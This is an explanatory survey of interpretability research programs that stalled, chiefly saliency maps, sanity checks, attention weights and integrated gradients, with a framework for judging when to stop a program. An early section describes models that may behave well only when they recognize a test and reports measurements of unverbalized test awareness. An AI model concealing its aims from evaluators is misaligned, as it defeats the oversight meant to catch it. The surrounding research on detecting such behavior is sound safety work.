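# Stalled interpretability research programs: why they stalled and how to decide when to stop one

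## What interpretability programs promise and how they stall

Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside neural networks, the systems behind most modern AI. Since the early 2010s, its large lines of work have included highlighting the pixels that mattered to a decision, labeling individual neurons, and testing networks for hidden knowledge of grammar. Several of these lines attracted years of work before most of their researchers left. In some cases they left after experiments undermined the approach, and in others for reasons that had little to do with evidence. Anyone deciding whether to put more time or money into such a line needs to know which happened.

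### What a network is made of

A neural network is a long calculation that turns one list of numbers into another. The input might be the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, or codes for tokens, which are the words and word fragments that a language model splits text into. The output might be a score for the label "cat", or a probability for every possible next token. The calculation runs in stages called layers, and each layer works on the results of earlier ones.

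A layer contains neurons. In the simplest design a neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed function $f$, which might replace every negative value with zero:

$$a = f(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

The result $a$ is the neuron's activation for that input. (Current language models use a somewhat more complicated calculation, but the same idea applies.) Training sets the weights by repeatedly adjusting them towards values that give better outputs. The weights stay fixed once training ends, while activations change with every input.

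A direction is a weighted combination of neurons. If two neurons have activations $a_1$ and $a_2$, then $0.6a_1 + 0.8a_2$ is a direction, and it yields one number per input, just as a neuron does. A layer has a fixed number of neurons but infinitely many directions. For much of the field's history, researchers have argued over whether neurons or directions are the meaningful units.

Anyone who has the model's file can read every weight and record every activation. But the numbers are unlabeled, and there are a lot of them. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) puts the count at millions of neurons for models with billions of weights.

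### Why people want to see inside

In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) review the most ambitious branch of the field, which tries to recover the procedures that a network has learned. They define understanding a network as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behavior, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal. Their goals include monitoring a system for signs of dangerous cognition, editing its mechanisms, predicting what it will do in new situations, and extracting knowledge that humans lack. This definition is demanding and useful because it rules out diagrams that don't help anyone predict or change anything.

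A network's behavior alone can mislead researchers about the procedure that produces it. One small network learned to do modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock face) using a version of the Fourier transform, a technique for breaking signals into waves, whereas a person would have carried the digits. Sharkey and colleagues note that researchers understood the network's method only in retrospect.

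The safety worry is that a model might pursue aims its developers didn't intend and still behave well whenever it recognizes a test. Its answers would then look the same as those of a model with good aims. Developers have relied on reading the reasoning that models write out before they answer, but that reasoning is becoming less informative. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

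Interpretability has already produced findings of this kind. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used a tool that translates activations into text to look for signs that the model represented a situation as a test. According to the May and June 2026 paper highlights in the newsletter *AI Safety at the Frontier*, the measured rate exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model's written output showed no such sign. The noise floor was 4%, so exceeding 5% is weak evidence. Better evidence is that the measure moved in the predicted direction when researchers raised or lowered the model's internal awareness of being tested and when they made the tests more realistic.

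A tool that could reliably report a model's aims would be very useful, but one that gave a reassuring reading whatever the aims were would be worse than none, because people would act on that reading.

### Methods, hypotheses and research programs

A method is a procedure, such as collecting the images that most strongly activate a given neuron. A hypothesis is a claim that could be false, such as "this neuron detects curves". A research program is a sustained line of work based on a claim about how networks can be understood and a family of methods. For example, one program combines the belief that people can understand a network neuron by neuron with the tools for doing so.

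Hypotheses, methods and research programs fail in different ways. A single experiment can quickly refute a hypothesis. A method, which is neither true nor false, fails if it is useless for the purpose at hand. A program rarely ends because of one result, since its supporters can drop a hypothesis, repair a method and carry on. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) describe how some researchers found faults in saliency maps (pictures or lists showing how much each part of an input is said to have mattered to an output) and designed more robust versions, in which others then found significant faults. Leavitt and Morcos regard this as science working as it should. But someone paying for the fourth round could fairly ask what would ever be enough reason to stop, a problem that the philosopher Imre Lakatos made central to his account of research programs.

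A program has stalled when its main promises are unmet and most of its researchers have left. A stalled program's central claim may be true or false, and stalled programs end up in quite different conditions.

Outright refutation is the rarest way for a program to stall. It requires a central claim specific enough to test and a result that contradicts it. The closest case concerns the claim that popular saliency maps reveal what a model has learned. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues replaced models' weights with random ones and found that many maps barely changed, though this result undermined only some saliency methods.

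More often, other work absorbs a program. People stop publishing under the old name, but tools built for another purpose still use its methods. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, present the J++ lens as a way to read out the concepts in a language model's middle layers. It uses gradients, which measure how much one number changes when another changes slightly, and layerwise relevance propagation, a technique from the heyday of saliency maps. Probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict a property from a network's activations, have also been reused. Linguists and engineers once used them to find out what language models had learned about grammar, and a 2025 review's page on *Monitoring concepts* lists probes for deception and for persuasion.

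A research program is dormant when few people extend its papers but nobody has shown that its central idea was wrong. Dormancy is the hardest condition to judge from outside, because a program with a bad idea looks the same as one that had bad luck.

Some stalled programs come back. Most researchers had given up on explaining language models through single neurons when, in October 2026, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that the field, himself included, had misread the evidence against this approach. Within weeks, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) and *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reported supporting experiments. The revival also has opponents. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured 23 models and found that larger ones need more neurons per token.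 Jacob Hilton, who works at the Alignment Research Center, put the share of a leading model's workings that anyone can explain at below 0.01%, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026).

Six programs cover most of this range. The years are approximate and mark when each drew the most new work.

| Program | Promise | Peak years | State in late 2026 |
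|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency maps | Show why a network gave a particular output by marking the parts of the input that mattered | 2013–2019 | Stalled as explanations; techniques absorbed into newer tools |
| Neuron labels | Explain a network through short descriptions of what makes each neuron active | 2015–2023 | Revived, and disputed |
| Probing for grammar | Show what a language model knows about grammar by predicting it from activations | 2016–2021 | Stalled as a theory of language models; probes absorbed into monitoring |
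| Finding beliefs without labels | Read off what a model holds to be true, with no human-marked answers | 2022–2023 | Largely dormant |
| Topology and manifolds | Explain a network by the shape that its activations form | 2018–2021 | Topology largely dormant; some work on curved surfaces (manifolds) continues |
| Sparse autoencoders | Rewrite activations as a few readable items from a large learned dictionary | 2023–2024 | In wide use, with lowered hopes |

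Research on sparse autoencoders does not meet the definition of a stall, at least not yet. Google DeepMind's team gave it lower priority after negative results, according to a post listed in *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, but Shone and Dunlap still count sparse autoencoders among the foundations of most current tools.

Evidence is only part of why researchers leave a program. Davies and Khakzar trace the move away from saliency maps to a change in the models. When most networks sorted images into categories, researchers naturally asked why a network had given a particular answer. Once they had general-purpose language models, they wanted to know what the models had learned, which a map of important pixels or words does not show. A program can stall because the field has stopped asking the question it was meant to answer, even though that question may still be useful to a hospital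 using an image classifier.

The broadest promise, a complete account of a network's mechanisms, has recently lost support too. Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues (2025) announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had turned from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to problems on which it could measure progress. Lindsey describes a similar shift at Anthropic over the past year towards work likely to help with safety within about 18 months.

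### Claims that nothing could refute

A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would show it to be wrong. Leavitt and Morcos, then at Facebook AI Research, argued that too many claims in interpretability failed this standard. They blamed the appeal of the field's methods, which produce striking pictures and memorable examples that give people a strong sense of understanding whether or not they accurately represent the network. Researchers seldom quantified their methods, checked that what they depicted mattered to the network, or ran controlled experiments on whether explanations helped their intended users.

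When a heat map highlights the ears in a photograph of a cat, a viewer concludes that the network recognizes cats by their ears. If the map had highlighted the whiskers, the viewer would have concluded that the network uses whiskers. The viewer would have accepted any sensible-looking map, so such a map is poor evidence that the method works.

Hand-picked examples cause a similar problem. A researcher with thousands of neurons to choose from can always display a few clear ones, but readers can't infer from those what the rest are like. Even a single neuron's best example can mislead. Leavitt and Morcos cite Ferenc Huszár's example of a neuron that responds to images of random static. A procedure that generates the neuron's "optimal" input may produce a plain gray square, which looks nothing like the images that activate it most in practice.

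Their remedy was to rewrite the claim until evidence could contradict it, and they worked through an example. The claim that "feature-selective neurons are the foundation" of a network's function can't be tested, because nobody can say what we would see if it were false. "If selectivity matters, we should find selective neurons" makes only a weak prediction, since some such neurons might appear by chance and might do nothing. A better version predicts that deleting selective neurons will lower the network's accuracy. The strongest version predicts that deleting neurons selective for curves will hurt accuracy on round objects, in proportion to how selective the neurons are. It also includes a competing hypothesis that the network relies on directions more than on single neurons, in which case zeroing a curve direction spread across many neurons should hurt accuracy more than deleting any one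 of them.

This position paper relies on two case studies, saliency maps and single neurons, chosen as cautionary tales, so it shows how the errors happen but not how common they are. The test it recommends is also inconclusive. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects findings that networks often contain redundant pathways, so deleting a part can change nothing because another part takes over. A defender whose prediction fails can therefore blame redundancy, sometimes correctly. How falsifiable the claim is depends a good deal on whether the defender specified beforehand which excuses would be acceptable.

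### The microprocessor study

Interpretability researchers rarely know how the network they are studying works, so they cannot easily tell whether a method's findings are true or only plausible. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, avoided the same problem in neuroscience by applying the field's standard tools to a system that engineers understand completely. They chose the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and reconstructed its wiring, which led to a simulation of all 3,510 of its switching transistors that was accurate enough to run old video games. Jonas and Kording treated Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall as if they were an animal's behaviors.

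The correct account of the chip is in any computer architecture textbook. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and moves or combines numbers held in small stores called registers. An arithmetic unit does the combining. It contains adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. A successful analysis would have recovered some of this hierarchy.

They began with lesions, the counterpart of deleting neurons from a network. They forced each transistor on, one at a time, and checked whether the system still drew the first frame of each game. Forcing on 1,565 of the transistors made no difference, while 1,560 stopped every game, 200 stopped two games, and 186 stopped exactly one. But no transistor on the chip is specific to one game, even if forcing it on stops only Donkey Kong. The transistors carry out simple operations such as addition, and knowing which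 ones a game needs before its first frame reveals little about what they do.

Jonas and Kording next tried tuning curves, which plot how often a unit fires against some property of the world. Much neuron labeling in AI rests on the same idea. A few transistors were strongly tuned to the brightness of the most recently displayed pixel. But Jonas and Kording knew that none of the five they plotted was directly related to that pixel's brightness, and they suspected that the tuning reflected differences between stages of the game.

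Other tools did a little better. An algorithm that sorted transistors by their connections found several "types", some of which matched real roles such as holding a stored value, although the chip has only one physical kind of transistor. Activity averaged over regions of the chip showed rhythms much like those in brain recordings, but on the chip they are by-products of the computation. Granger causality, which tests whether one signal's past helps predict another's future, correctly showed that the registers influence the accumulator, the store that holds running results, but it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers when the chip ran Pitfall.

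Last, Jonas and Kording compressed the activity of every transistor into six components and compared these with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. Some components tracked the chip's clock, and one tracked the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. These findings are true, but they don't explain how the processor works. According to the methods section, they chose six components because that number gave the most interpretable results, and they displayed particularly interpretable ones. In selecting results this way, they were deliberately following a normal practice that Leavitt and Morcos would later warn against.

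None of the tools recovered the hierarchy. The simulation produced about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second, so a lack of data was not the reason.

How far this applies to neural networks is debatable. A small team designed the 6502 with hardly any redundancy, whereas training produces networks with plenty. Jonas and Kording urged caution about generalizing and conceded that lesions would have been much more informative if they had controlled which instructions the chip was running. Interpretability researchers have that control because they can give a network any input, including pairs that differ in a single word. The study still shows that an analysis can be careful, repeatable and statistically clear yet miss how the system works, and that nobody would notice from the results alone. It does not prove that lesions or tuning curves are worthless.

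The opposite test uses a system with nothing to find. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and got apparent brain responses from the standard analysis. The paper's AI version runs 300 sentences from film reviews through BERT, a language model, with random weights. There were still correlations with the reviews' sentiment, and a probe predicted sentiment better than chance. According to the paper, an ordinary statistical correction would remove the correlations, but the harder cases are those in which an effect is large compared with chance and no larger than the same method finds in a random network.

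### Six questions for any program

These studies suggest which questions to ask about a program and in what order. The order matters because a bad answer to an early question usually makes the later answers worthless. For example, there is no point in asking whether a model uses a feature if the method would have reported the same feature in a random network. Someone who wants an explanation has to start at the top of the list, but someone who only wants a working tool could reasonably start at the bottom, where a quick comparison may settle the matter.

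1. Does the output depend on what the model learned? Run the method on the same network with random weights. If the result hardly changes, it describes the input, or the method.
2. Is it accurate? Check each description against inputs that nobody used in writing it, including inputs that should leave the neuron inactive.
3. Does the model use what the method finds? This takes an intervention, which means changing an activation or a weight on purpose and watching the output. The chip's transistors really were tuned to brightness, and the tuning had no direct bearing on their job.
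4. Is the thing found the thing claimed? A transistor whose loss stops only Space Invaders is one that the game needs, so it passes the test of use. "Space Invaders transistor" is still the wrong name for part of an adder.
5. Does it predict anything? A description should say something in advance about new inputs, or about the next model, that could turn out to be wrong.
6. Does it beat simpler methods? The comparison is with a baseline, the simplest competing method run on the same task. For a monitor, that may mean nothing fancier than having a second model read the first one's answers.

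## Saliency maps: does the picture depend on what the model learned?

A saliency map gives each pixel of an image a number and displays the numbers as a picture. A viewer can't easily tell whether a network that had learned nothing would have produced much the same picture. The best-known test of this appeared in 2018, five years after saliency maps became popular.

### How to compute a map

If a classifier's score for "cat" were simply a weighted sum of pixel values, the size of each weight would show how much its pixel mattered. A deep network is more complicated, but Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used the fact that close to any one image $I_0$ it behaves roughly like a weighted sum:

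$$S_c(I) \approx w^\top I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

Here $S_c$ is the score for class $c$, and $w$ is the gradient, which lists how fast the score rises or falls as each pixel value changes. Backpropagation, which also computes gradients during training, finds all of $w$ in one backward pass. A color pixel has three values and so three gradients, and Simonyan and colleagues used the largest absolute value among them.

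Take an "image" of two pixels, $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 1$, and a network with two hidden neurons:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\ x_1 + 2x_2) = 4, \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\ 3x_1 - x_2) = 5$$

Let the cat score be $2h_1 - h_2 = 3$. Its gradient is $2 \times 1 - 3 = -1$ for the first pixel and $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$ for the second, so the map shows 1 and 5. As a check, increasing $x_2$ from 1 to 1.1 raises the score from 3 to 3.5. If the dog score is $h_1 - 2h_2$, its gradients are $-5$ and $4$, so the dog map shows 5 and 4 and differs from the cat map, as it should.

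Gradient maps of real photographs look speckled. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, got much sharper pictures from a variant called guided backpropagation. In an ordinary backward pass, an inactive neuron passes no gradient back. Guided backpropagation also blocks every negative gradient arriving at a neuron from the layer above, which removes neurons that lower the class's score. In the example, $h_2$ lowers the score of both animals, so only $h_1$ remains. The cat map becomes 2 and 4 and the dog map becomes 1 and 2, which look identical after the software rescales them for display.

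Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, stopped the backward pass partway. A convolutional network, long the standard design for images, slides small filters across the picture. Each filter produces a grid of activations that records where its pattern turned up. Grad-CAM takes the grids $A^k$ from the last convolutional layer, averages the gradient of the class score over each grid's $Z$ cells, and uses the averages as weights:

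$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

Suppose there are two grids. The first has an activation of 4 in its top left cell and an average gradient of 0.5. The second has an activation of 8 in that cell and an average gradient of −0.1. The top left cell of the map is then $0.5 \times 4 - 0.1 \times 8 = 1.2$. The map is coarse, 14 by 14 cells in the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues describe, so they enlarged it to cover the image. For finer detail, they multiplied it by a guided backpropagation map and called the product Guided Grad-CAM.

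They did so although they had noticed that guided backpropagation gave nearly identical maps for the cat and the dog in a photograph of both. Springenberg and colleagues had remarked that their method does not compute a true gradient. Both warnings were published before 2018, but people kept using the method because its pictures were so clear.

### Randomizing the network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) used two methods to destroy what the network had learned while keeping the image and the network's design fixed.

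The weight test replaced trained weights with random ones, starting at the output and working down until no trained weights were left, and redrew the map at each stage. A second version randomized one layer at a time and left the others intact. The label test shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a handwritten 3 might carry the label 7, and trained a new network until it had memorized more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network can only guess on new images, because the shuffling left no relationship between images and labels to learn. If its maps look like those of a network trained on the correct labels, the maps do not depend on that relationship.

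Adebayo and colleagues randomized Inception v3 in 17 stages. This network had been trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories. They also used small networks, some convolutional and some not, trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothing (Fashion MNIST). They ran the label test only on the small networks.

They measured the similarity between maps in four ways. Two were rank correlations, which compare how two maps rank the pixels; one used signed pixel values and the other ignored the signs. The third, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares brightness, contrast and pattern patch by patch, and the fourth compares the directions of edges. To calibrate these measures, they compared the gradient maps of 50 images against random noise, and all four were close to zero.

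| Method | Random weights | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Map changes | Map changes |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Map changes and breaks into pieces |
| Gradient × input; integrated gradients | Signs scramble almost at once, outlines remain | Signs change, outlines remain |
| Guided backpropagation | Hardly any change | Some change, but most of the digit still shows |

Adebayo and colleagues concluded that gradients and Grad-CAM pass the weight test, and that guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM fail it. Grad-CAM's pass is less clear, though. Its SSIM scores on Inception v3 were among the highest, along with those of the two failing methods, perhaps because enlarging a coarse map makes it smooth whatever it shows.

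The middle case in the table arises from multiplying gradients by pixel values. Gradient × input does this directly, and integrated gradients does something similar after averaging gradients along a path from a blank image. The background of a digit image is zero, so the product is zero there too, and the digit's outline appears even if the gradients are random numbers.

Adebayo and colleagues applied guided backpropagation to a network trained to estimate children's ages from X-rays of their bones, and then to the same network with random weights. The two maps were virtually indistinguishable, so a radiologist would have found the random network's map as reassuring as the trained network's.

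They also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, a classical image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness. It uses no network or training data, yet its output closely resembled several of the saliency maps, especially those from guided backpropagation and its variants. The reason is easiest to see in a network that applies a single 3-by-3 filter and sums its outputs. The gradient at a pixel then depends only on which of the nine filter positions around it are active. Across a patch of plain sky, the same positions are active everywhere, so the gradient is constant. At the edge of a bird's wing, the pattern changes and a line appears in the map. The line comes from the convolutional design itself, but a viewer who sees the bird's outline concludes that the network relied on the bird.

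### Why guided backpropagation redraws the image

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, had worked out the mathematics some months earlier. They began with a network of random weights that has one convolutional layer. Each of its $N$ filters $w^{(i)}$ looks at a small patch $y$ of the image, and a second random weight $V_i$ connects the filter to the class score. Both kinds of weight come from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation $c$. The patch's share of the guided backpropagation map is approximately

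$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max(0,V_i)\; w^{(i)}\,\mathbf{1}\big[w^{(i)}\!\cdot y>0\big]\;\approx\;\frac{c^2}{2\pi}\,\frac{y}{\lVert y\rVert}$$

The bracketed term is 1 when the filter is active on the patch and 0 otherwise. A random filter is active only if it points at least slightly in the patch's direction. When we average many active filters, their sideways parts cancel and the part along $y$ remains. The factor $\max(0,V_i)$ is never negative, so its average is positive and doesn't change that direction. Adding up all the patches gives roughly the original image, whichever class we chose.

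An ordinary gradient has $V_i$ in place of $\max(0,V_i)$, so positive and negative values cancel and the map is noise. Blocking negative gradients during the backward pass therefore explains both why the pictures are sharp and why they lack content.

The approximation needs many filters relative to the size of a patch. For patches of 3 by 3 pixels in three colors, Nie and colleagues estimate that at most about a thousand filters are needed to bring the error below 0.1. A fully connected network, in which every neuron takes the whole image as input, would need impractically many neurons. In their experiments, one with 70,000 hidden neurons reconstructed the image less well than a convolutional network with 64 filters.

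Training changes the result somewhat. Trained filters respond to particular patterns, so guided backpropagation recovers only the parts of the image that contain them. Nie and colleagues found that in VGG-16, an image classifier, the convolutional layers determine which parts are recovered, and the choice of class hardly matters. They drew maps for two randomly chosen classes on each of 10,000 ImageNet images, and the distance between the two maps was far smaller for guided backpropagation than for gradients. They also altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that the network labeled it "busby", a kind of fur hat. The gradient map changed a great deal, but the guided backpropagation map still showed the panda.

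### Other reasons for failing the test

A map can also stay the same for reasons unrelated to the method. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, pointed out that a digit image contains only a digit. The correct map for a trained network highlights the digit, and so may the map for a random network, since there is nothing else to highlight. ImageNet photographs, with one object in the middle, have much the same problem. The task is a confounder because it determines both what the trained network learns and which images the researcher tests it on.

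They therefore built tasks in which the right answer covers only part of the image. In one task, each image joined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon. The correct label was always the object that belonged to a fixed group of five, which included espresso. A network trained on these pairs reached about 77% accuracy. Its maps highlighted the espresso and left out the baboon, while a random network's maps highlighted both. Both plain gradients and guided backpropagation showed this difference.

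So guided backpropagation can reflect what a network has learned. The evidence is a set of example pictures for two methods, without similarity scores, but it is hard to explain any other way. It also fits what Nie and colleagues found. A network trained to ignore baboons may well have convolutional layers that filter them out, and guided backpropagation shows what gets through those layers. This tells us something about the network as a whole, but much less about why it scored one class above another on a given image.

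Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found fault with the measurement and with the randomization. The measurement problem is that noise gets the best score. SSIM contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of two maps within a patch, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C$ is a small constant. Unrelated noise has a covariance of zero, which pushes the similarity almost to zero, and low similarity counts as a pass. Gradients in networks of this type are known to resemble noise, so part of their good result may come from being noisy.

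The randomization works from the top down, which is a problem because the lower layers stay trained until near the end. If those layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the whole network still won't, whatever the upper layers do, and a faithful map should stay blank there. Strongly active neurons also tend to stay influential. A theorem by Binder and colleagues implies that when one group of neurons is at least ten times as active as another group of the same size, random weights give the weaker group the larger share of a positive contribution at most about 3% of the time. In networks with skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged, randomizing a layer may barely change the output, and then the map shouldn't change much either.

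Binder and colleagues also compared the methods with a blurring test, which ranked them differently from the weight-randomization test. On 1,000 ImageNet images and three networks, they blurred the regions that each map rated highest and measured how far the network's score fell. Guided backpropagation did much better than gradients on this test. They concede that blurred images are unnatural inputs, so this test has flaws too. They recommend using randomization only to check whether the weights affect the map, and never to rank methods that pass.

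The case against using guided backpropagation to explain a particular classification is strong, despite the objections to the 2018 result. The method fails the test even when every layer is random, where the argument about lower layers does not apply. The confounding argument does apply there, and the noise argument weakens the contrast with plain gradients. But neither explains why guided backpropagation produces nearly the same map for a cat and a dog in one photograph with one trained network. That comparison involves no random network, and noise would make the maps less alike. The test result overstates the case for plain gradients, but they do carry some information. Simonyan and colleagues used gradient maps to locate objects in a 2013 contest without ever training on marked locations, and had an error rate of 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner.

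A saliency method that fails the weight test on one network design can pass it on another, and a pass may not carry over either. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) ran the test on three systems that find and label objects in photographs. The choice of system affected the results more than the choice of saliency method. On one system, EfficientDet-D0, guided backpropagation scored as well as integrated gradients. Guided backpropagation differs from the plain gradient only at the function that sets negative values to zero, and EfficientDet-D0 does not use that function, so the two methods become identical. Padmanabhan and colleagues scored the maps partly by eye on 15 images, but this result follows from the definition of guided backpropagation.

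### Attention weights as explanations

Attention weights looked like a ready-made saliency map to researchers who worked on text. An attention layer gives each token a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and passes on the weighted average of the tokens' activations. If "brilliant" gets a weight of 0.6 in a film review that the network rates as positive, that weight seems to show that the network relied on the word.

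In 2019, Jain and Wallace argued against this in *Attention is not Explanation*. On eight classification datasets and two question-answering tasks, they found that attention weights agreed only weakly with gradients and with the effect of leaving a word out, although those two measures agreed well with each other. When they shuffled the attention weights of trained networks, or searched for weights as different as possible from the originals, the predictions often barely changed. To see how this can happen, suppose three tokens would produce scores of 2, 2 and 0 on their own. Weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 give a score of 1.8, and so do weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, even though a different token now has the largest weight.

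Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations but not the argument from alternative weights. A network learns the parameters that compute its attention weights together with its other parameters. Jain and Wallace instead chose new attention weights separately for each text, which doesn't show that any trained network would produce them. The existence of another explanation also doesn't make the first one false.

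Their own tests used six two-way classification tasks and LSTMs, an older kind of language network that reads a text token by token. First they forced all the attention weights to be equal and measured the change in F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both misses and false alarms. On two sets of news articles the score barely fell, from 0.964 to 0.960 and from 0.942 to 0.934. The networks didn't need attention for these tasks, so altering it could not show much about explanation. On hospital records of diabetes the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706. They also trained eight networks from different random starting points to see how much the attention weights varied from that alone. The weights varied a lot for patients without diabetes, which made Jain and Wallace's extreme alternatives less impressive.

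Finally, they took the attention weights from one network and fixed them inside a simpler one that processes each token separately. If the weights mark useful tokens, they should help the simpler network. They compared these weights with equal weights, with weights that the simpler network learned for itself, and with "adversarial" weights from a network they had trained to predict the same answers while attending to different tokens.

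| Weights given to the simple network | Diabetes | Anemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the original network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversarial | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights clearly carry information that the network learned, and the adversarial weights are much worse on three of the four tasks. On the anemia task the two are equally good, so Jain and Wallace's objection still holds there. Even the favorable results show only that the weights identify useful words. A network could attend to a useful word and still base its answer on something else, especially since an LSTM's activation at one word also reflects the words around it.

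Neither side clearly won the dispute. According to *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024), some later work found that the answer depends heavily on the task. *Order in the Court* (2021) lists several redesigns of attention meant to make its weights more faithful, and cites Bastings and Filippova, who asked in 2020 why anyone needed attention for explanations when saliency methods already existed. Both sides had drawn their conclusions from LSTMs with a single attention layer, whereas current language models have dozens.

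### Running the test on a new method

Randomizing weights requires no training and takes little time, so there is rarely a good excuse for skipping it. The criticisms above suggest a better procedure than the original one:

1. Write down what the map is supposed to show, choose the similarity measure, and set the pass mark before looking at any maps. If the sign of a value has a meaning, keep it. According to Binder and colleagues, integrated gradients fails the layer-by-layer test without signs and passes with them.
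2. Randomize every layer, several times over, and compare the maps on at least a few hundred images.
3. Find out what counts as similar. Maps from two networks trained from different random starts give a realistic upper value, and maps paired with noise give a lower one.
4. Put an edge detector and a noise generator through the same test. The edge detector should fail. The noise generator will pass, and a new method that scores no differently from it has earned nothing.
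5. When randomizing layer by layer, record how much the network's output changes at each step. A map that stays the same while the output stays the same has done nothing wrong.
6. Repeat the test on images that contain something the network should ignore, and ask for maps of two different classes on the same image.
7. If training is cheap, add the label test.

Published checks often fall well short of this. *SUNY* (2023) presents a new saliency method and claims that it passes based on one example image. In *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (2021), every method compared passed, so the test gave no reason to choose one over another.

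People also read too much into a pass. A program could use the network's weights as the seed for a random number generator and color the pixels accordingly. Its maps would change completely with every change to the weights, but we would learn nothing about the network from them. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that its maps changed when the weights did, and takes this to suggest that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees", which doesn't follow.

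## Saliency maps: do they predict the model or help its users?

A saliency map can mislead its users even if it depends on everything the network has learned. Users may want to predict how the model would respond to a different input, or to find out whether it relies on something it should ignore. Researchers have tested both uses with mathematics, retrained networks and human volunteers, and the popular methods mostly did badly.

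### Integrated gradients

*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) describes an early period in which researchers compared saliency methods mainly by how their maps looked. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, found no experiment that could distinguish a bad map from a misbehaving model or from the side effects of unnatural test images. So they listed properties that any good method should have and designed integrated gradients to have them.

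The method compares the input $x$ with a reference input $x'$ that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image. (The literature calls this the baseline.) It moves in a straight line from $x'$ to $x$, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by the change in each input value:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

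The resulting attributions add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, the difference between the two outputs. This property is called completeness.

Let $f(x) = \min(x, 1)$, with $x = 2$ and a reference of 0. The gradient is 1 until $x$ reaches 1 and 0 after that, so its average between 0 and 2 is 0.5 and the attribution is $2 \times 0.5 = 1$, which equals $f(2) - f(0)$. Sundararajan and colleagues used this function to argue against plain gradients, which give 0 at $x = 2$ even though the output has risen from 0 to 1. But the 0 correctly shows that a small change in $x$ from 2 does not change the output, and an attribution of 1 does not show this.

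Completeness also doesn't determine how to divide the total among the inputs. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 3$ and a reference of zero, integrated gradients assigns the whole change to $x_1$. SHAP, another complete method, assigns half to each input. It switches the features to their actual values one at a time and averages each feature's effect over every possible order. Sundararajan and colleagues conceded that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective, but argued that integrated gradients was unique among methods of its type in treating interchangeable inputs alike. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that others later found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims.

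### The impossibility theorems

In 2021, a team studying the entry requirements of cancer trials computed a SHAP value for each requirement and concluded that those with values near zero had no effect on the trial's measure of patient survival. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that this kind of inference is invalid in general.

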